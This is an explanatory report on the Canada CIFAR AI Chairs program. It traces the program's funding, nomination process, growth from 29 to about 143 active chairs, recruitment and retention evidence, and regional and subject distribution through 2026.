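# The growth of the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program since 2019

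## What a Canada CIFAR AI Chair is and who pays for it

The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program funds artificial intelligence research at Canadian universities and hospitals. A chair is a five-year award to a researcher, usually a professor, who keeps a university post and gets extra money for students, research costs and salary. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit, runs the program, and the federal government funds it. Each chairholder is affiliated with one of Canada's three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or the Vector Institute in Toronto.

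The program grew out of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which the government launched in 2017 as the world's first national AI strategy. CIFAR describes the goal as recruiting leading researchers to Canada and keeping those already there. The reasoning is that strong researchers attract students, and companies then want to be near both.

In April 2019, CIFAR put the value of a chair at up to $1 million (all sums here are in Canadian dollars), according to *CIFAR expands Canada CIFAR AI Chairs Program to 46* (Davidson, 2019). In May 2026, it announced $24 million for 42 new and renewed chairs, according to *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026). The average now looks lower than the 2019 maximum, at about $570,000 per chair, though without a split between new chairs and renewals it is hard to tell whether one costs less than the other. By comparison,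 a separate federal program, the Canada Excellence Research Chairs, gives each holder $10 million over seven years.

### From nomination to appointment

An institute (Amii, Mila or the Vector Institute) nominates a researcher for a chair. An International Scientific Advisory Committee reviews the nomination and makes a recommendation to CIFAR's board of directors. For the first chairs, the committee had members from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook, Stanford, Princeton and the French National Center for Scientific Research.

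This gives the institutes a lot of control, because the committee can judge only the candidates they put forward. The mix of chairs therefore reflects the institutes' recruiting plans as well as the committee's view of scientific quality. An institute can also choose researchers in other provinces. Yuhong Guo, for example, works at Carleton University in Ottawa and holds a chair through Amii in Edmonton. It is unclear how selective the review is, because CIFAR's announcements of April 2019 and May 2026 include the successful candidates but not the number rejected.

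### What the money buys

The best breakdown of spending comes from the federal department that funds the program, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). In its evaluation of the money it gives CIFAR, ISED (2022) listed four permitted uses:

- salaries and training for graduate students
- a salary supplement for the chairholder
- administrative costs such as travel and publication
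- minor hardware and equipment

At one unnamed institute, 42% of spending between January 2019 and March 2021 went to graduate students and 40% to supplements to professors' salaries. The evaluators took this as confirming what interviewees had told them, that much of the money supports students, though almost as much went to the professors themselves. Supplements of that size make sense in a program that competes with foreign universities and technology companies for the same people. The figures cover only one institute early in the program, so they may not hold for the other two or for later years.

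Chairs rarely depend on this money alone. In the same evaluation's survey, 43 of 51 respondents from the AI strategy (84%) also had grants from Canada's three main research councils, which makes it hard to credit a paper or a graduate to the chair funding specifically. However, in the survey for ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), 42% of the chairs who responded said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's support, and 85% named the flexibility to recruit researchers and students as a benefit.

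### The first two budgets

The 2017 federal budget provided $125 million for the first phase of the strategy, including $86.5 million (69%) for chairs. The money went from ISED to CIFAR, which passed it on to the institutes. CIFAR kept 7% of the strategy's funding for administration, coordination and a program on AI and society.

At the full $1 million each, $86.5 million would pay for 86 chairs, but the program had 105 by March 2021. Either the average award was already below the maximum, or the next budget covered some of the cost of these chairs, or both.

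The 2021 budget added $443.8 million over ten years for a second phase, including $162.2 million for CIFAR to attract and retain academic talent. The $162.2 million funds the chairs, but it had other uses too. CIFAR (2022) planned to continue recruiting and retaining chairs alongside work on AI for health, energy and the environment, and research on AI's effects on society. ISED's later evaluation put CIFAR's funding for 2021 to 2031 at $208 million. That is close to the sum of the $162.2 million and another $48 million that the 2021 budget gave CIFAR for its general research programs. Most of those programs have nothing to do with AI, so $208 million is not a reliable figure for the chairs' budget.

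Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* that the May 2026 round committed the last $24 million of the $162.2 million. CIFAR had not yet spent all of this money, since the new five-year terms run to 2031. Other chairs end sooner, and CIFAR could say only that every current position had funding until at least March 2027.

In July 2025, CIFAR and the institutes asked the government for another $186 million to extend the program to 2036, warning that Canada would soon be unable to recruit more AI researchers through it. The government did not immediately agree, and instead announced a broader update of the national strategy.

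### What "AI for All" provides

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the new strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026, two weeks after CIFAR committed the last of the old money. In ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the government promised to expand the program "from 130 to nearly 200 researchers". The strategy gives no dollar figure alongside that promise, although it does for other items, such as $130 million for commercialization at the three institutes. The launch release, Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), mentions "investments" in the chairs without an amount. CIFAR welcomed the plan in its *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) but gave no amount either.

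Press coverage narrows the gap only a little. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) reported that the $2.3 billion in total spending includes funding for about 70 more chairs. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported commitments of over $200 million to the three institutes and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Together, the commercialization money and $50 million for the safety institute would account for $180 million of that. Some of the rest could be for chairs, but this is a guess.

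The size of the promised increase is also uncertain. The figure of 70 is based on the government's starting point of 130, but CIFAR had counted 143 chairs in May, and University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* also uses 143 as the starting point. From 143, the increase is at most 57. At the 2019 ceiling of $1 million each, 57 to 70 more chairs would cost $57 million to $70 million for one term. Renewing the existing chairs would add to that, so the $186 million that CIFAR and the institutes requested is probably a better guide to the cost of continuing the whole program.

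"AI for All" probably pays for the chairs that CIFAR appointed in October 2026, though the evidence is indirect. HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026) reports that CIFAR created six new chairs, and the University of British Columbia's computer science department announced one for Peter West the same month in *Dr. Peter West named Canada CIFAR AI Chair* (2026). McGill University's November notice, *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, also reports six new chairs, presumably the same ones, and places the program under "AI for All", but a university news item is weak evidence about a federal budget line. The stronger evidence is that CIFAR had already allocated all the earlier money in May, so new chairs needed new money unless CIFAR reused funds from people who had left early.

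### The first cohort and how to count chairs

CIFAR named the first 29 chairs on 3 December 2018, at the strategy's first annual meeting. It also announced $30 million in funding, or roughly $1 million per chair, and a goal of attracting and retaining "more than 50" researchers (CIFAR, 2018). The first chairs included both established and early-career scientists, whose subjects ranged from reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward) to cryptography and medical diagnosis. About half were starting their first faculty jobs in Canada. These 29 chairs and the goal of more than 50 are the baseline for measuring later growth.

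CIFAR labels each chair "recruited" or "retained". Recruited chairs took a first faculty post in Canada or came from a job abroad, while retained chairs were already working in the country. When the program reached 46 chairs in April 2019, 24 were recruited and 22 retained. Being labelled "retained" is not in itself evidence that a chair would otherwise have left Canada.

A renewal gives an existing chair another term without adding anyone to the program. CIFAR often announces renewals and new appointments together, so counting the names can overstate the program's growth. Of the 42 names in the May 2026 round, 22 were new and 20 were renewals. The same renewal can also appear in separate announcements. Timothy O'Donnell of McGill is listed as a renewal in both CIFAR's May list and McGill's November notice.

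The most important distinction is between the named total and the number of active chairs. The named total is everyone who has ever held a chair, so it can only rise. Active chairs are those with a funded chair on a given date, and their number falls whenever someone leaves or a term ends without renewal. The text of "AI for All" contains both sorts of figure: the program stands at 130 chairs in one passage and has funded "over 150" researchers in another. (The 130 is probably an old count of active chairs, since federal data had 129 in 2023–24.)

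Different records suit different questions:

| Record | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements of rounds | Dates and names of new chairs | Departures go unreported |
| Federal program data | Active chairs, year by year | Totals without names |
| CIFAR's online directory | Each chair's university and institute | No appointment dates |
| Self-identification data | Gender and other personal characteristics | Some people decline to answer |
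| Surveys of chairs | Motives and opinions | Only those who reply count |

### The two federal evaluations

Much of the program data and all of the survey evidence above come from two reviews by ISED's Audit and Evaluation Branch. The department that pays for the chairs therefore also evaluated them, though through a separate branch.

The first review, from May 2022, covered all of ISED's funding to CIFAR from April 2016 to March 2021. The evaluators read documents and program data, carried out five case studies (one on each AI institute and two on other CIFAR programs) and held 31 interviews. They also received 219 survey replies, a response rate of 30%. Most came from CIFAR's other researchers, and 52 came from AI chairs, equal to about half of the 105 chairs active in March 2021.

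The later review covered the strategy's second phase and drew on 38 interviews, four case studies and several surveys, including one that 72 of 120 chairs (60%) answered. That response was a clear improvement on the earlier survey's, so the later survey is the better guide to what chairs think.

Both reviews asked beneficiaries whether the program benefits them, and neither did much to correct for the bias this can introduce. The 2022 evaluators warned that many interviewees helped to deliver the program or received its money, and tried to compensate by promising confidentiality and checking answers against other evidence. The later evaluators listed as limitations only the early stage of some projects and the difficulty of separating the strategy's effects from those of other federal programs. Yet few if any of their interviewees appear to have been disinterested. They interviewed six ISED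 managers, 14 executives or board members of organizations that deliver the strategy, 15 people from a group made up of chairs and members of the scientific advisory committee, and three members of a CIFAR program committee.

I would trust the answers more on some questions than on others.

In the first survey, 39 of 52 chairs (75%) said they had considered a job abroad, as did 61% in the second. Chairs know best whether they considered one, but that does not mean they had an offer. Later, 84% of chairs told evaluators that the strategy was "extremely important", but they have an obvious reason to say so because they receive its money. The counts of active chairs avoid this problem because they come from program records.

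The later review's cover is dated January 2025, but the evaluators covered the period up to 31 March 2025 and used results for the 2024–25 fiscal year, which ended that day, so they must have finished after that. The cover date may be a misprint, and January 2026 would fit the contents, but the exact date is unconfirmed. The yearly chair counts stop at 2023–24.

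## How the number of chairs grew from 29 to more than 140

CIFAR appointed its first 109 chairs in just over two years, from December 2018 to January 2021. It added the next 36 over almost five years, then appointed 28 in 2026. The last column of the table is a running total of new chairs, which gives an estimate of the total number named.

| Announced | New | Renewed | Total stated at the time | Running sum of new chairs |
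|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 29 | – | 29 | 29 |
| April 2019 | 17 | – | 46 | 46 |
| December 2019 | 34 | – | 80 | 80 |
| January 2021 | 29 | – | more than 100 | 109 |
| 2022 | 8 | – | – | 117 |
| April 2023 | 8 | 7 | 126 | 125 |
| February 2024 | 5 | 3 | more than 120, before this round | 130 |
| Second half of 2024 | 3 | – | – | 133 |
| April 2025 | 3 | 7 | – | 136 |
| July 2025 | 2 | 4 | – | 138 |
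| October 2025 | 2 | 10 | – | 140 |
| December 2025 | 5 | 6 | – | 145 |
| May 2026 | 22 | 20 | 143 | 167 |
| October 2026 | 6 | 1 (also in May's list) | – | 173 |

### From 29 chairs to more than 100

The 17 chairs named in April 2019 brought the program to 46, just short of its original goal of "more than 50". The next round added 34, still the most in any round, for a total of 80 (Davidson, 2019, *Canada’s top international AI talent grows to 80*). Two of the new chairs were "Facebook CIFAR AI Chairs", part of a US$2.625 million partnership between CIFAR and Facebook, so the federal government may not have paid for all 80.

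The next announcement came thirteen months later. Davidson (2021), in *Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program surges past 100*, reported another 29 chairs but gave no exact total. The four rounds (29 + 17 + 34 + 29) add up to 109.

### Why growth slowed after 2021

The rounds then became much smaller. CIFAR added eight chairs in 2022 (BetaKit, *CIFAR appoints 8 new AI chairs*), another eight in April 2023 (BetaKit, *CIFAR names eight new AI chairs*), and five in February 2024 (Sandusky, 2024, *CIFAR welcomes five new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). The only evidence of a later round in 2024 is a headline in CIFAR's news archive about three new chairs at the Vector Institute, which its position in the archive dates to between June and November.

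Four more rounds in 2025 added 12 new chairs in total. Brooks (2025) reported them in *Strengthening Canada’s AI talent ecosystem* (April), *New and returning AI talent at CIFAR* (July), *Advancing AI research in Canada* (October) and *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (December).

The government seems to have planned for the slowdown, though CIFAR gave no reason for it in these announcements. The federal target for the second phase was 135 active chairs by March 2026, according to ISED's later evaluation. The program had 105 in March 2021, so it needed a net gain of only six a year. It had gained 37 and then 25 in the two years before March 2021.

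The second phase's $162.2 million over ten years is about $16 million a year, slightly less than the first phase's $17 million a year, and it had to support many more chairs. Renewals also took a growing share of the money. From April 2023 to December 2025, CIFAR announced 37 renewals and 28 new chairs, and each renewal used money that could have funded a new chair.

### The jump in 2026

Amii accounted for most of the jump, with 20 of the 22 new chairs in May 2026, and 15 of those 20 work at the University of Alberta. University of Alberta's *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* (2026) explains that in 2023 Amii promised the university $30 million for hiring, which the university used, with CIFAR's support, to appoint 25 researchers. Amii's *Canada builds on its AI research strength with $24M investment* (2026) also credits this campaign, which it calls the "AI+X cluster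 hire", for the new chairs. The campaign probably began to raise the numbers before 2026, since five of the 12 new chairs in 2025 were at the same university.

The budget gave CIFAR a reason to start a large round of five-year terms in 2026. The ten-year funding ends in 2031, as Hemmadi noted, so those terms only just fit. Starting a year later would have required shorter terms or new money.

Reports of the May round disagree about how many of the 42 chairs were new. BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent* gives 20 new chairs and 22 renewals, but the names in Davidson's announcement for CIFAR add up to 22 new chairs and 20 renewals. The difference probably comes from the layout of CIFAR's list, which puts Amii's 20 new chairs under "New Appointments" but the Vector Institute's two, Tim Rudner and Ohad Shamir, under "Nominations". Counting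 only the first group as new would produce BetaKit's figures. CIFAR listed Vector's renewals separately, so 22 is the better figure for new chairs.

The October round added only six chairs, including Eva Portelance at HEC Montréal, David Meger and AJung Moon at McGill University, and probably Peter West at UBC Computer Science. If nobody left over the summer, the six would bring the program to 149 active chairs.

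Timothy O'Donnell's renewal is listed in both the May and October rounds, but there was probably only one. O'Donnell first became a chair in December 2019, so one renewal was due by 2026. A second five-year term within five months makes little sense. McGill may have included the May renewal in its autumn news.

### Departures and late starts

The best source for the number of active chairs is ISED's program data. ISED's 2022 evaluation includes the data up to March 2021, and the later evaluation covers the period from then to March 2024. The 2025 figure comes from CIFAR's 2024–25 impact report, and the May 2026 figure comes from CIFAR's announcement.

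| Date | Active chairs | New chairs announced by then |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 43 | 29 |
| March 2020 | 80 | 80 |
| March 2021 | 105 | 109 |
| March 2022 | 113 | 109 |
| March 2023 | 121 | 117 |
| March 2024 | 129 | 130 |
| March 2025 | 126 | 133 |
| May 2026 | 143 | 167 |

In March 2021, there were four fewer active chairs than CIFAR had announced. Some people may have left by then or not yet started. CIFAR sometimes names a chair before the job begins. Its December 2019 list, for example, has Aishwarya Agrawal "starting 2020" at the Université de Montréal.

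In other years, the active count is higher than the number announced. In 2019, this is because CIFAR announced 17 chairs on 8 April, a week after the federal fiscal year ended, and most of them must have started before the year ended.

A similar delay could explain 2022 and 2023. Jeff Clune and Linglong Kong, whose chairs became public in 2022, both received renewals in May 2026, less than four years later. If they served full five-year terms, they started in about 2021. The table of rounds may also be missing a few appointments. BetaKit's total of 126 in April 2023 is one more than the sum of the rounds, so the running sum is best read as a minimum.

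By May 2026, the gap had grown to 24, and departures are the only plausible explanation for most of it. Many of those departures seem to be recent. The program had 126 active chairs in March 2025, and new appointments would have brought the total to 160 by May 2026 if everyone had stayed. The actual total was 143, which suggests that about 17 people left in little more than a year (or 14, if the 126 already included the three chairs announced in April 2025).

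The terms of the large December 2019 group were also running out at this time. Of those 34 chairs, only 16 appear in the renewal lists that CIFAR published from 2025 to May 2026. CIFAR may have renewed or extended some of the other 18 without announcing it. Still, the program has to replace a dozen or more people a year just to stay the same size.

The departures also make it doubtful that the program met its federal target of 135 chairs by the end of March 2026. Without the 22 new chairs announced that May, it would have had 121. It could have met the target only if many of the new chairs had started before CIFAR announced them. Otherwise, it passed 135 about two months late.

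### How many researchers came to Canada

When the program passed 100 chairs in January 2021, François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, said that Canada had "attracted more than 100 of the world's top AI researchers". This was an overstatement, since ISED counted only 55 of the 105 chairs active two months later as recruited and the other 50 as retained.

CIFAR's announcement had the same problem. It welcomed "29 international researchers", but the new chairs included Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, who were already professors at the University of Alberta. CIFAR's own figures allow a rough check:

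- April 2019: 24 of the first 46 chairs were recruited
- December 2019: 21 of the 34 new chairs were recruited
- January 2021: 57 chairs in total had taken their first faculty post in Canada

If the figure of 57 includes everyone CIFAR counted as recruited, 12 of the 29 chairs in the January 2021 round were recruited and the other 17 were retained.

Even 55 may be too high as a count of people who moved to Canada, because somebody who finished a doctorate in Montreal and then became a professor there would also count as recruited. By 2022, the minister, Champagne, was using a more careful figure. According to BetaKit, he said the first phase had created over 100 chairs and brought 50 international researchers to Canada.

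CIFAR did not use the two labels in its May 2026 list, so there is no comparable figure for the latest growth. Some of the new chairs came from abroad. According to Hemmadi, Jocelyn Chen and Erin Grant moved from New York University, and Russell Dinnage moved from Florida International University. The University of Alberta said its campaign had brought 25 researchers "to Alberta", which could include people from other provinces.

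### Whether the chairs kept people in Canada

Retention is harder to measure than recruitment because it depends on what people would have done without a chair. The main evidence is the two federal surveys, in which 75% and later 61% of the chairs who replied had considered a job abroad. They stayed, but not necessarily because of the chair.

The surveys went only to current chairs, so they left out people the program had failed to keep, such as those who gave up the chair for a job abroad. This also makes the fall from 75% to 61% hard to interpret. Chairs may have become more settled, or the most restless may have already left. The respondents also differed between surveys, because the program had grown and only some chairs replied each time.

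Another problem is that researchers have reasons to stay besides the chair. Elissa Strome, who runs the AI strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that some leading researchers choose Canadian universities for the quality of life and the chance to join a network of colleagues. The program is partly responsible for the network, but not for the quality of life. A better test would compare departures among chairs with departures among similar researchers whom the institutes nominated but CIFAR turned down.

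Some chairs who stay in Canada also divide their attention between academia and industry. Clune had recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that investors valued at US$4 billion in its first funding round, when CIFAR renewed his chair in May 2026. Several of the December 2019 chairs held posts at DeepMind, Google Brain or Microsoft Research alongside their university jobs.

### Canada's share of the top researchers

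The program grew fastest between March 2019 and March 2022, when the number of active chairs rose from 43 to 113. Canada's share of the most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022, according to a later evaluation by ISED. Unless the worldwide group more than tripled in those three years, the number of elite researchers in Canada also fell.

This is a poor result for a strategy meant to attract and keep leading researchers, but the share might have fallen further without the chairs. Many chairs were also in their first faculty jobs, and three years was too little time to expect them to join the world's elite.

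The more recent figures count papers rather than people, so they cannot show whether the 3% has recovered. CIFAR's impact report for 2024–25 ranks Canada fifth for its share of the 100 most-cited AI publications. In June 2026, CIFAR repeated a fifth-place ranking for highly cited publications.

CIFAR also describes the chairs as the "third-highest-impact AI research cluster in the world". Strome attributed this to CIFAR's own data, but the May 2026 announcement does not explain what counts as a cluster or which clusters CIFAR compared. Even if the ranking is right, it describes the quality of the chairs' work, and Canada could still employ a smaller share of the world's top AI researchers than it did in 2019.

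## Where the chairs work and what they study

Each of the three institutes has led the program's growth at some point. Mila had more than half of the new chairs in December 2019, the Vector Institute had about half of those from 2022 to 2025, and Amii had 20 of the 22 in May 2026. The counts below cover only new chairs and come from CIFAR's announcements, except for the 2022 split, which BetaKit reported.

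| Announced | Amii | Mila | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 5 | 19 | 10 |
| January 2021 (23 of 29 names) | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 2022 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| April 2023 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2024 (two rounds) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2025 (four rounds) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| May 2026 | 20 | 0 | 2 |

### Which institute has the most chairs

Growth slowed the most at Mila, which added six chairs from 2022 to 2025 and none in May 2026, possibly because it had so many existing chairs to keep. From April 2025 to May 2026, CIFAR announced 18 renewals at Mila and only two new chairs. But in October 2026, at least two of the six new chairs, David Meger and AJung Moon, were Mila members, according to McGill University.

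The current split among the institutes is harder to establish. Of the first 100 chairs in CIFAR's alphabetical directory in July 2026 (Abdalla to Robeva), 40 were at Mila, 32 at Amii and 26 at Vector. The directory listed no institute for the other two, but CIFAR had elsewhere placed Mathias Lécuyer at Amii and Wenhu Chen at Vector.

This count understates Amii's share. Five of its May 2026 appointees belong in that part of the alphabet but were not yet in the directory, and many of its best-known chairs, such as Richard Sutton and Martha White, come later. Adding everyone CIFAR has appointed or renewed since April 2023 gives Amii about 55 chairs, Mila 46 and Vector 35. Seven of the 143 chairs remain unplaced, so Amii is probably now the largest of the three, though not by much.

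Amii's own figure is much lower, probably because it reported a single round as the total. In May 2026, Amii described itself as "home to 32" chairs, the number of new and renewed chairs it had in that month's round.

### Why Amii had most of the 2026 round

The official explanation is the University of Alberta's $30 million hiring campaign. Each person hired got a tenure-track job at the university and became eligible for a chair nomination (Amii, 2026). The campaign therefore gave one institute a large group of potential nominees at about the same time.

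The original plan was to hire 20 new professors, with a focus on health, energy and Indigenous initiatives (University of Alberta, *U of A and Amii usher in a new wave*, 2023). Amii's money came through CIFAR from the federal AI strategy, which helped pay for both the hiring and the chairs. Only five of the 20 jobs were in computing science, and the other 15 were interdisciplinary (Taproot Edmonton, *Amii funds 20 new research chairs in AI at U of A*, 2023).

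Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, told Hemmadi that the institute was looking for people "who have a foot in two different domains". The May 2026 list fits that description, as the new chairs include a biologist (Russell Dinnage) and a cognitive scientist (Erin Grant). It is less clear how closely Amii kept to the original subjects, because its 2026 release mentions biology, health, neuroscience and outer space, but not energy or Indigenous initiatives.

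The campaign also does not explain the whole round, since five of Amii's 20 new chairs work at the University of British Columbia (UBC) or Simon Fraser University, which had no part in it. Amii also had 12 renewals, eight of them for people from the January 2021 round, whose five-year terms were ending. In total, Amii received 32 of the 42 places, 24 of them at the University of Alberta, as CTV News reported.

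### Working far from the institute

The institute that nominates a chair need not be nearby, because the chair's employer is a university or hospital. Amii has chairs in Vancouver, Regina and Ottawa. Mila has them at Université Laval in Quebec City and has had one at the Université de Sherbrooke, while Vector's include Graham Taylor at Guelph and several at Waterloo and UBC. The first 100 names in the July 2026 directory break down as follows, with Lécuyer and Wenhu Chen under the institutes given above:

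| University | Chairs | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta | 23 | Amii |
| McGill | 17 | Mila |
| Montréal | 16 | Mila |
| Toronto | 15 | Vector |
| British Columbia | 10 | 5 Amii, 5 Vector |
| Waterloo | 6 | Vector |
| Simon Fraser | 4 | Amii |
| Polytechnique Montréal | 4 | Mila |
| Laval | 2 | Mila |
| HEC Montréal | 1 | Mila |
| Carleton | 1 | Amii |
| Queen's | 1 | Vector |

UBC is the clearest example of how little you can tell about where chairs work from their institute. Five of its ten chairs belong to an institute in Edmonton and five to one in Toronto, both outside British Columbia.

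Distance probably makes some difference. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto told Brooks that shared desks at the Vector Institute's office made collaborations "significantly more interactive", and a Vector chair in Vancouver cannot easily use those desks. Other benefits depend less on location. Yaoliang Yu, a Vector chair at Waterloo, mentioned computer clusters and CIFAR's workshops, and Courtney Paquette of McGill told Brooks that the program's annual meeting had led to contacts across the country.

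### The share outside the three hubs

In December 2019, seven of the 34 new chairs (21%) worked outside the Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto areas: four at Laval, one at Sherbrooke and two at Waterloo. In May 2026, nine of the 42 new and renewed chairs (also 21%) worked outside those areas, including five of the 22 new chairs (23%).

The program changed more than these two rounds show. From April 2023 to December 2025, ten of the 25 new chairs whose universities CIFAR listed worked outside the three hubs (40%, counting McMaster University in Hamilton as outside Toronto). In February 2024, three of the five new chairs were at UBC. The share outside the hubs fell back in 2026 because the Alberta campaign added so many people in Edmonton. Of the first 100 people in the directory, 24 work outside the hubs.

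In 2019, all seven chairs outside the hubs were in Quebec or Ontario, in the same province as their institute. In May 2026, seven of the nine chairs outside the hubs were in the Vancouver area, with one each in Ottawa and Regina. The program has spread west, mostly to Vancouver, which has strong universities but no national institute.

### Provinces without a chair

Chairs work in six of the ten provinces. Manitoba, New Brunswick, Newfoundland and Labrador, and Prince Edward Island have none in the lists up to May 2026. Saskatchewan and Nova Scotia seem to have only one chair each, Sandra Zilles at the University of Regina and Frank Rudzicz at Dalhousie University. Rudzicz is in CIFAR's 2025 directory, and his term was renewed in April 2023, so it should last until 2028.

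Whether this is a problem depends partly on what the program is for. Concentrating researchers draws students and companies to one place, while spreading them out lets more universities benefit. According to ISED, people interviewed for the later federal evaluation disagreed about regional disparities, but most thought the structure balanced regional strengths with a coherent national approach. The evaluators also noted that the institutes' work includes standard national elements meant to reduce regional inequity.

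The majority view deserves some caution because the evaluators did not interview people from universities without a chair as a separate group, and those people would be the most likely to complain about regional balance. The evaluators also asked about the whole strategy, and their report does not count chairs by province.

### Why old lists need care

CIFAR's web pages can change years after publication. Davidson's January 2021 announcement reported 29 new chairs, but the page now lists only 23. The page seems to use current profiles, since it shows Dale Schuurmans at Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023. People whose profiles CIFAR removed have probably disappeared from the announcement too.

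The table's count for each institute in that round is therefore a minimum. Vector's is almost certainly too low, because the University of Toronto counted four of its own computer scientists among the 29 at the time, and only three Vector names remain. The December 2019 announcement still lists all 34 names, so its figures are more reliable.

Of the 94 names from Abdalla to Robeva in a spring 2025 version of the directory, 11 were missing by July 2026. If the rest of the program lost people at the same rate, about 15 of its 126 chairs would have left, which fits the earlier estimate of 14 to 17 departures. But a missing name is weak evidence that any one person has left, because the directory can be slow to add people.

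### From theory to robots

The directory does not list chairs' research fields, so the best evidence on what they study comes from announcements and chairs' descriptions of their own work. These sources show the range of subjects in the program, but not the share of chairs working on each.

Some chairs work on the mathematics behind machine learning. Gauthier Gidel at the Université de Montréal studies what happens when generative models train repeatedly on their own output. Elina Robeva at UBC uses algebra and statistics to find causal relationships in complicated data, including large climate data sets, according to Sandusky.

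Reinforcement learning remains a strength, especially in Edmonton. Adam White told Brooks about a project that uses it to adjust the lighting in a vertical farm so that plants grow better. Rupam Mahmood, also at Alberta, works on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its initial training. Mahmood said one paper in *Nature* took four years and that short-term funding could not have supported such work. In Montreal, Meger's lab helped develop TD3, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

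David Adelani at McGill develops better translation and speech tools for African and Indigenous languages. In computer vision and graphics, Derek Nowrouzezahrai builds mathematical models of light and motion that film studios and game companies have used, according to *Canada's AI leadership strengthened through new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (Sandusky, 2023). Evan Shelhamer at UBC wants to make satellite data easier to use.

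Several chairs work on robots. At Simon Fraser, Angelica Lim studies the emotional abilities of human-like machines, while Mo Chen works on self-driving cars, drones and household robots. Meger wants robots to operate in forests and oceans as well as indoors. Liam Paull, at the Université de Montréal, told Brooks in October 2025 that robotics had "arguably over-promised and under-delivered". He hopes generative models will give robots better general knowledge of the world.

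### Health, climate and materials

Health research ranges from hospital tools to basic neuroscience. Mohamed Abdalla is helping Alberta's public health service develop and deploy AI, and Xiaoxiao Li at UBC analyzes medical images and clinical notes. J. Quinn Lee and Guillaume Lajoie study how AI and neuroscience can inform each other.

Materials research has some of the most specific goals. Alán Aspuru-Guzik told the University of Toronto that developing a new material typically takes $10 million and ten years. The aim was to cut this to $1 million and one year, and perhaps eventually to $100,000 and a month. At Alberta, J. Terence Blaskovits looks for new molecules to use in products such as solar cells and OLED lights, according to Brooks. This work is also relevant to energy and climate, so a count of chairs by subject would depend on how it classified people who fit two categories.

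### Philosophy, linguistics and law

Chairs outside computer science and engineering have always been a small minority. In Davidson's December 2019 list, only three of the 34 chairs had no listed post in either field: Marc-Antoine Dilhac in philosophy, Timothy O'Donnell in linguistics and Courtney Paquette in mathematics and statistics.

CIFAR later added Catherine Régis, who works on health law and AI regulation at the Université de Montréal, and Geoffrey Rockwell, a professor of philosophy and digital humanities at Alberta. But the July 2026 directory no longer included Dilhac or Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar listed in the 2025 version. Few chairs work in these fields, so one or two departures make a large difference.

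### The themes CIFAR emphasized

CIFAR's announcements have highlighted different subjects over time:

| Round | Main themes |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | Medical imaging, brain mapping, responsible AI, robotics, vision, language |
| January 2021 | Health, climate change, responsible AI |
| December 2025 | Fundamental AI, robotics, health, science and materials |
| May 2026 | Healthcare and biotech, sustainable energy, safe and trustworthy AI |

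Health appears among the themes in 2019, 2021 and 2026. Overall, the themes shifted from technical specialties in 2019 toward public goals in 2021 and 2026. This partly follows government policy, since the strategy's second phase prioritized health, energy, the environment, fundamental science and responsible AI.

The themes are a poor guide to what the chairs as a whole study. Robotics, for example, is missing from the May 2026 summary but remained part of the program, and Meger was appointed that October. The themes "responsible AI" in 2021 and "safe and trustworthy AI" in 2026 may also describe much of the same research.

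### Safety and governance

Several chairs study AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Papernot studies both security threats to machine learning and "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Zhijing Jin at Toronto simulates groups of AI agents to understand their behaviour and inform safety measures. Moon, an engineer at McGill, develops ways to test the safety of whole robotic systems before deployment. Hemmadi also identified David Duvenaud at Toronto as a safety researcher.

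Others focus on rules and institutions. Régis studies how to regulate AI nationally and internationally, and Blair Attard-Frost, who became a chair at Alberta in May 2026, is prominent in Canadian AI policy debates. Matt Kusner at Polytechnique Montréal works on privacy and regulation, including the rights and responsibilities of the public and model developers.

Two of these chairs, Papernot and Régis, also co-direct the Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program, which CIFAR runs separately from the chairs program. Wenhu Chen's directory entry also lists the program, along with a project on reducing bias against dialects. No other entry among the first 100 names has this label, not even Duvenaud's, so the label would be a bad way to count safety researchers.

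CIFAR announced its first AI safety Catalyst Grants in June 2025. ISED's evaluators found that CIFAR's general AI Catalyst grants required applicants to work with a chair. If the safety grants have the same rule, they would involve more chairs in AI safety work than the directory suggests.

The chairs' flexible funding also makes it easier to move into AI safety. People interviewed for the evaluation gave it as an example of a subject chairs could switch to quickly. A chair's original research description may therefore be out of date well before the five-year term ends.

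### What the research was used for

The later federal survey asked chairs how others had applied their research. Chairs could choose more than one answer:

| Use | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Changes to university courses or programs | 55% |
| Indirect transfer of knowledge to commercial products or services | 53% |
| Direct transfer, such as patents | 44% |
| Health care | 39% or 9% |
| Policy or programs | 27% |
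| Environment | 17% |
| Best practices in manufacturing, health care and other fields | 16% |
| Security | 9% |

ISED printed the health-care item twice, once with 39% and once with 9%, so neither figure is reliable alone without a correction. The 39% seems more plausible given how many chairs work on health, and the 9% may belong to another answer whose label ISED left out.

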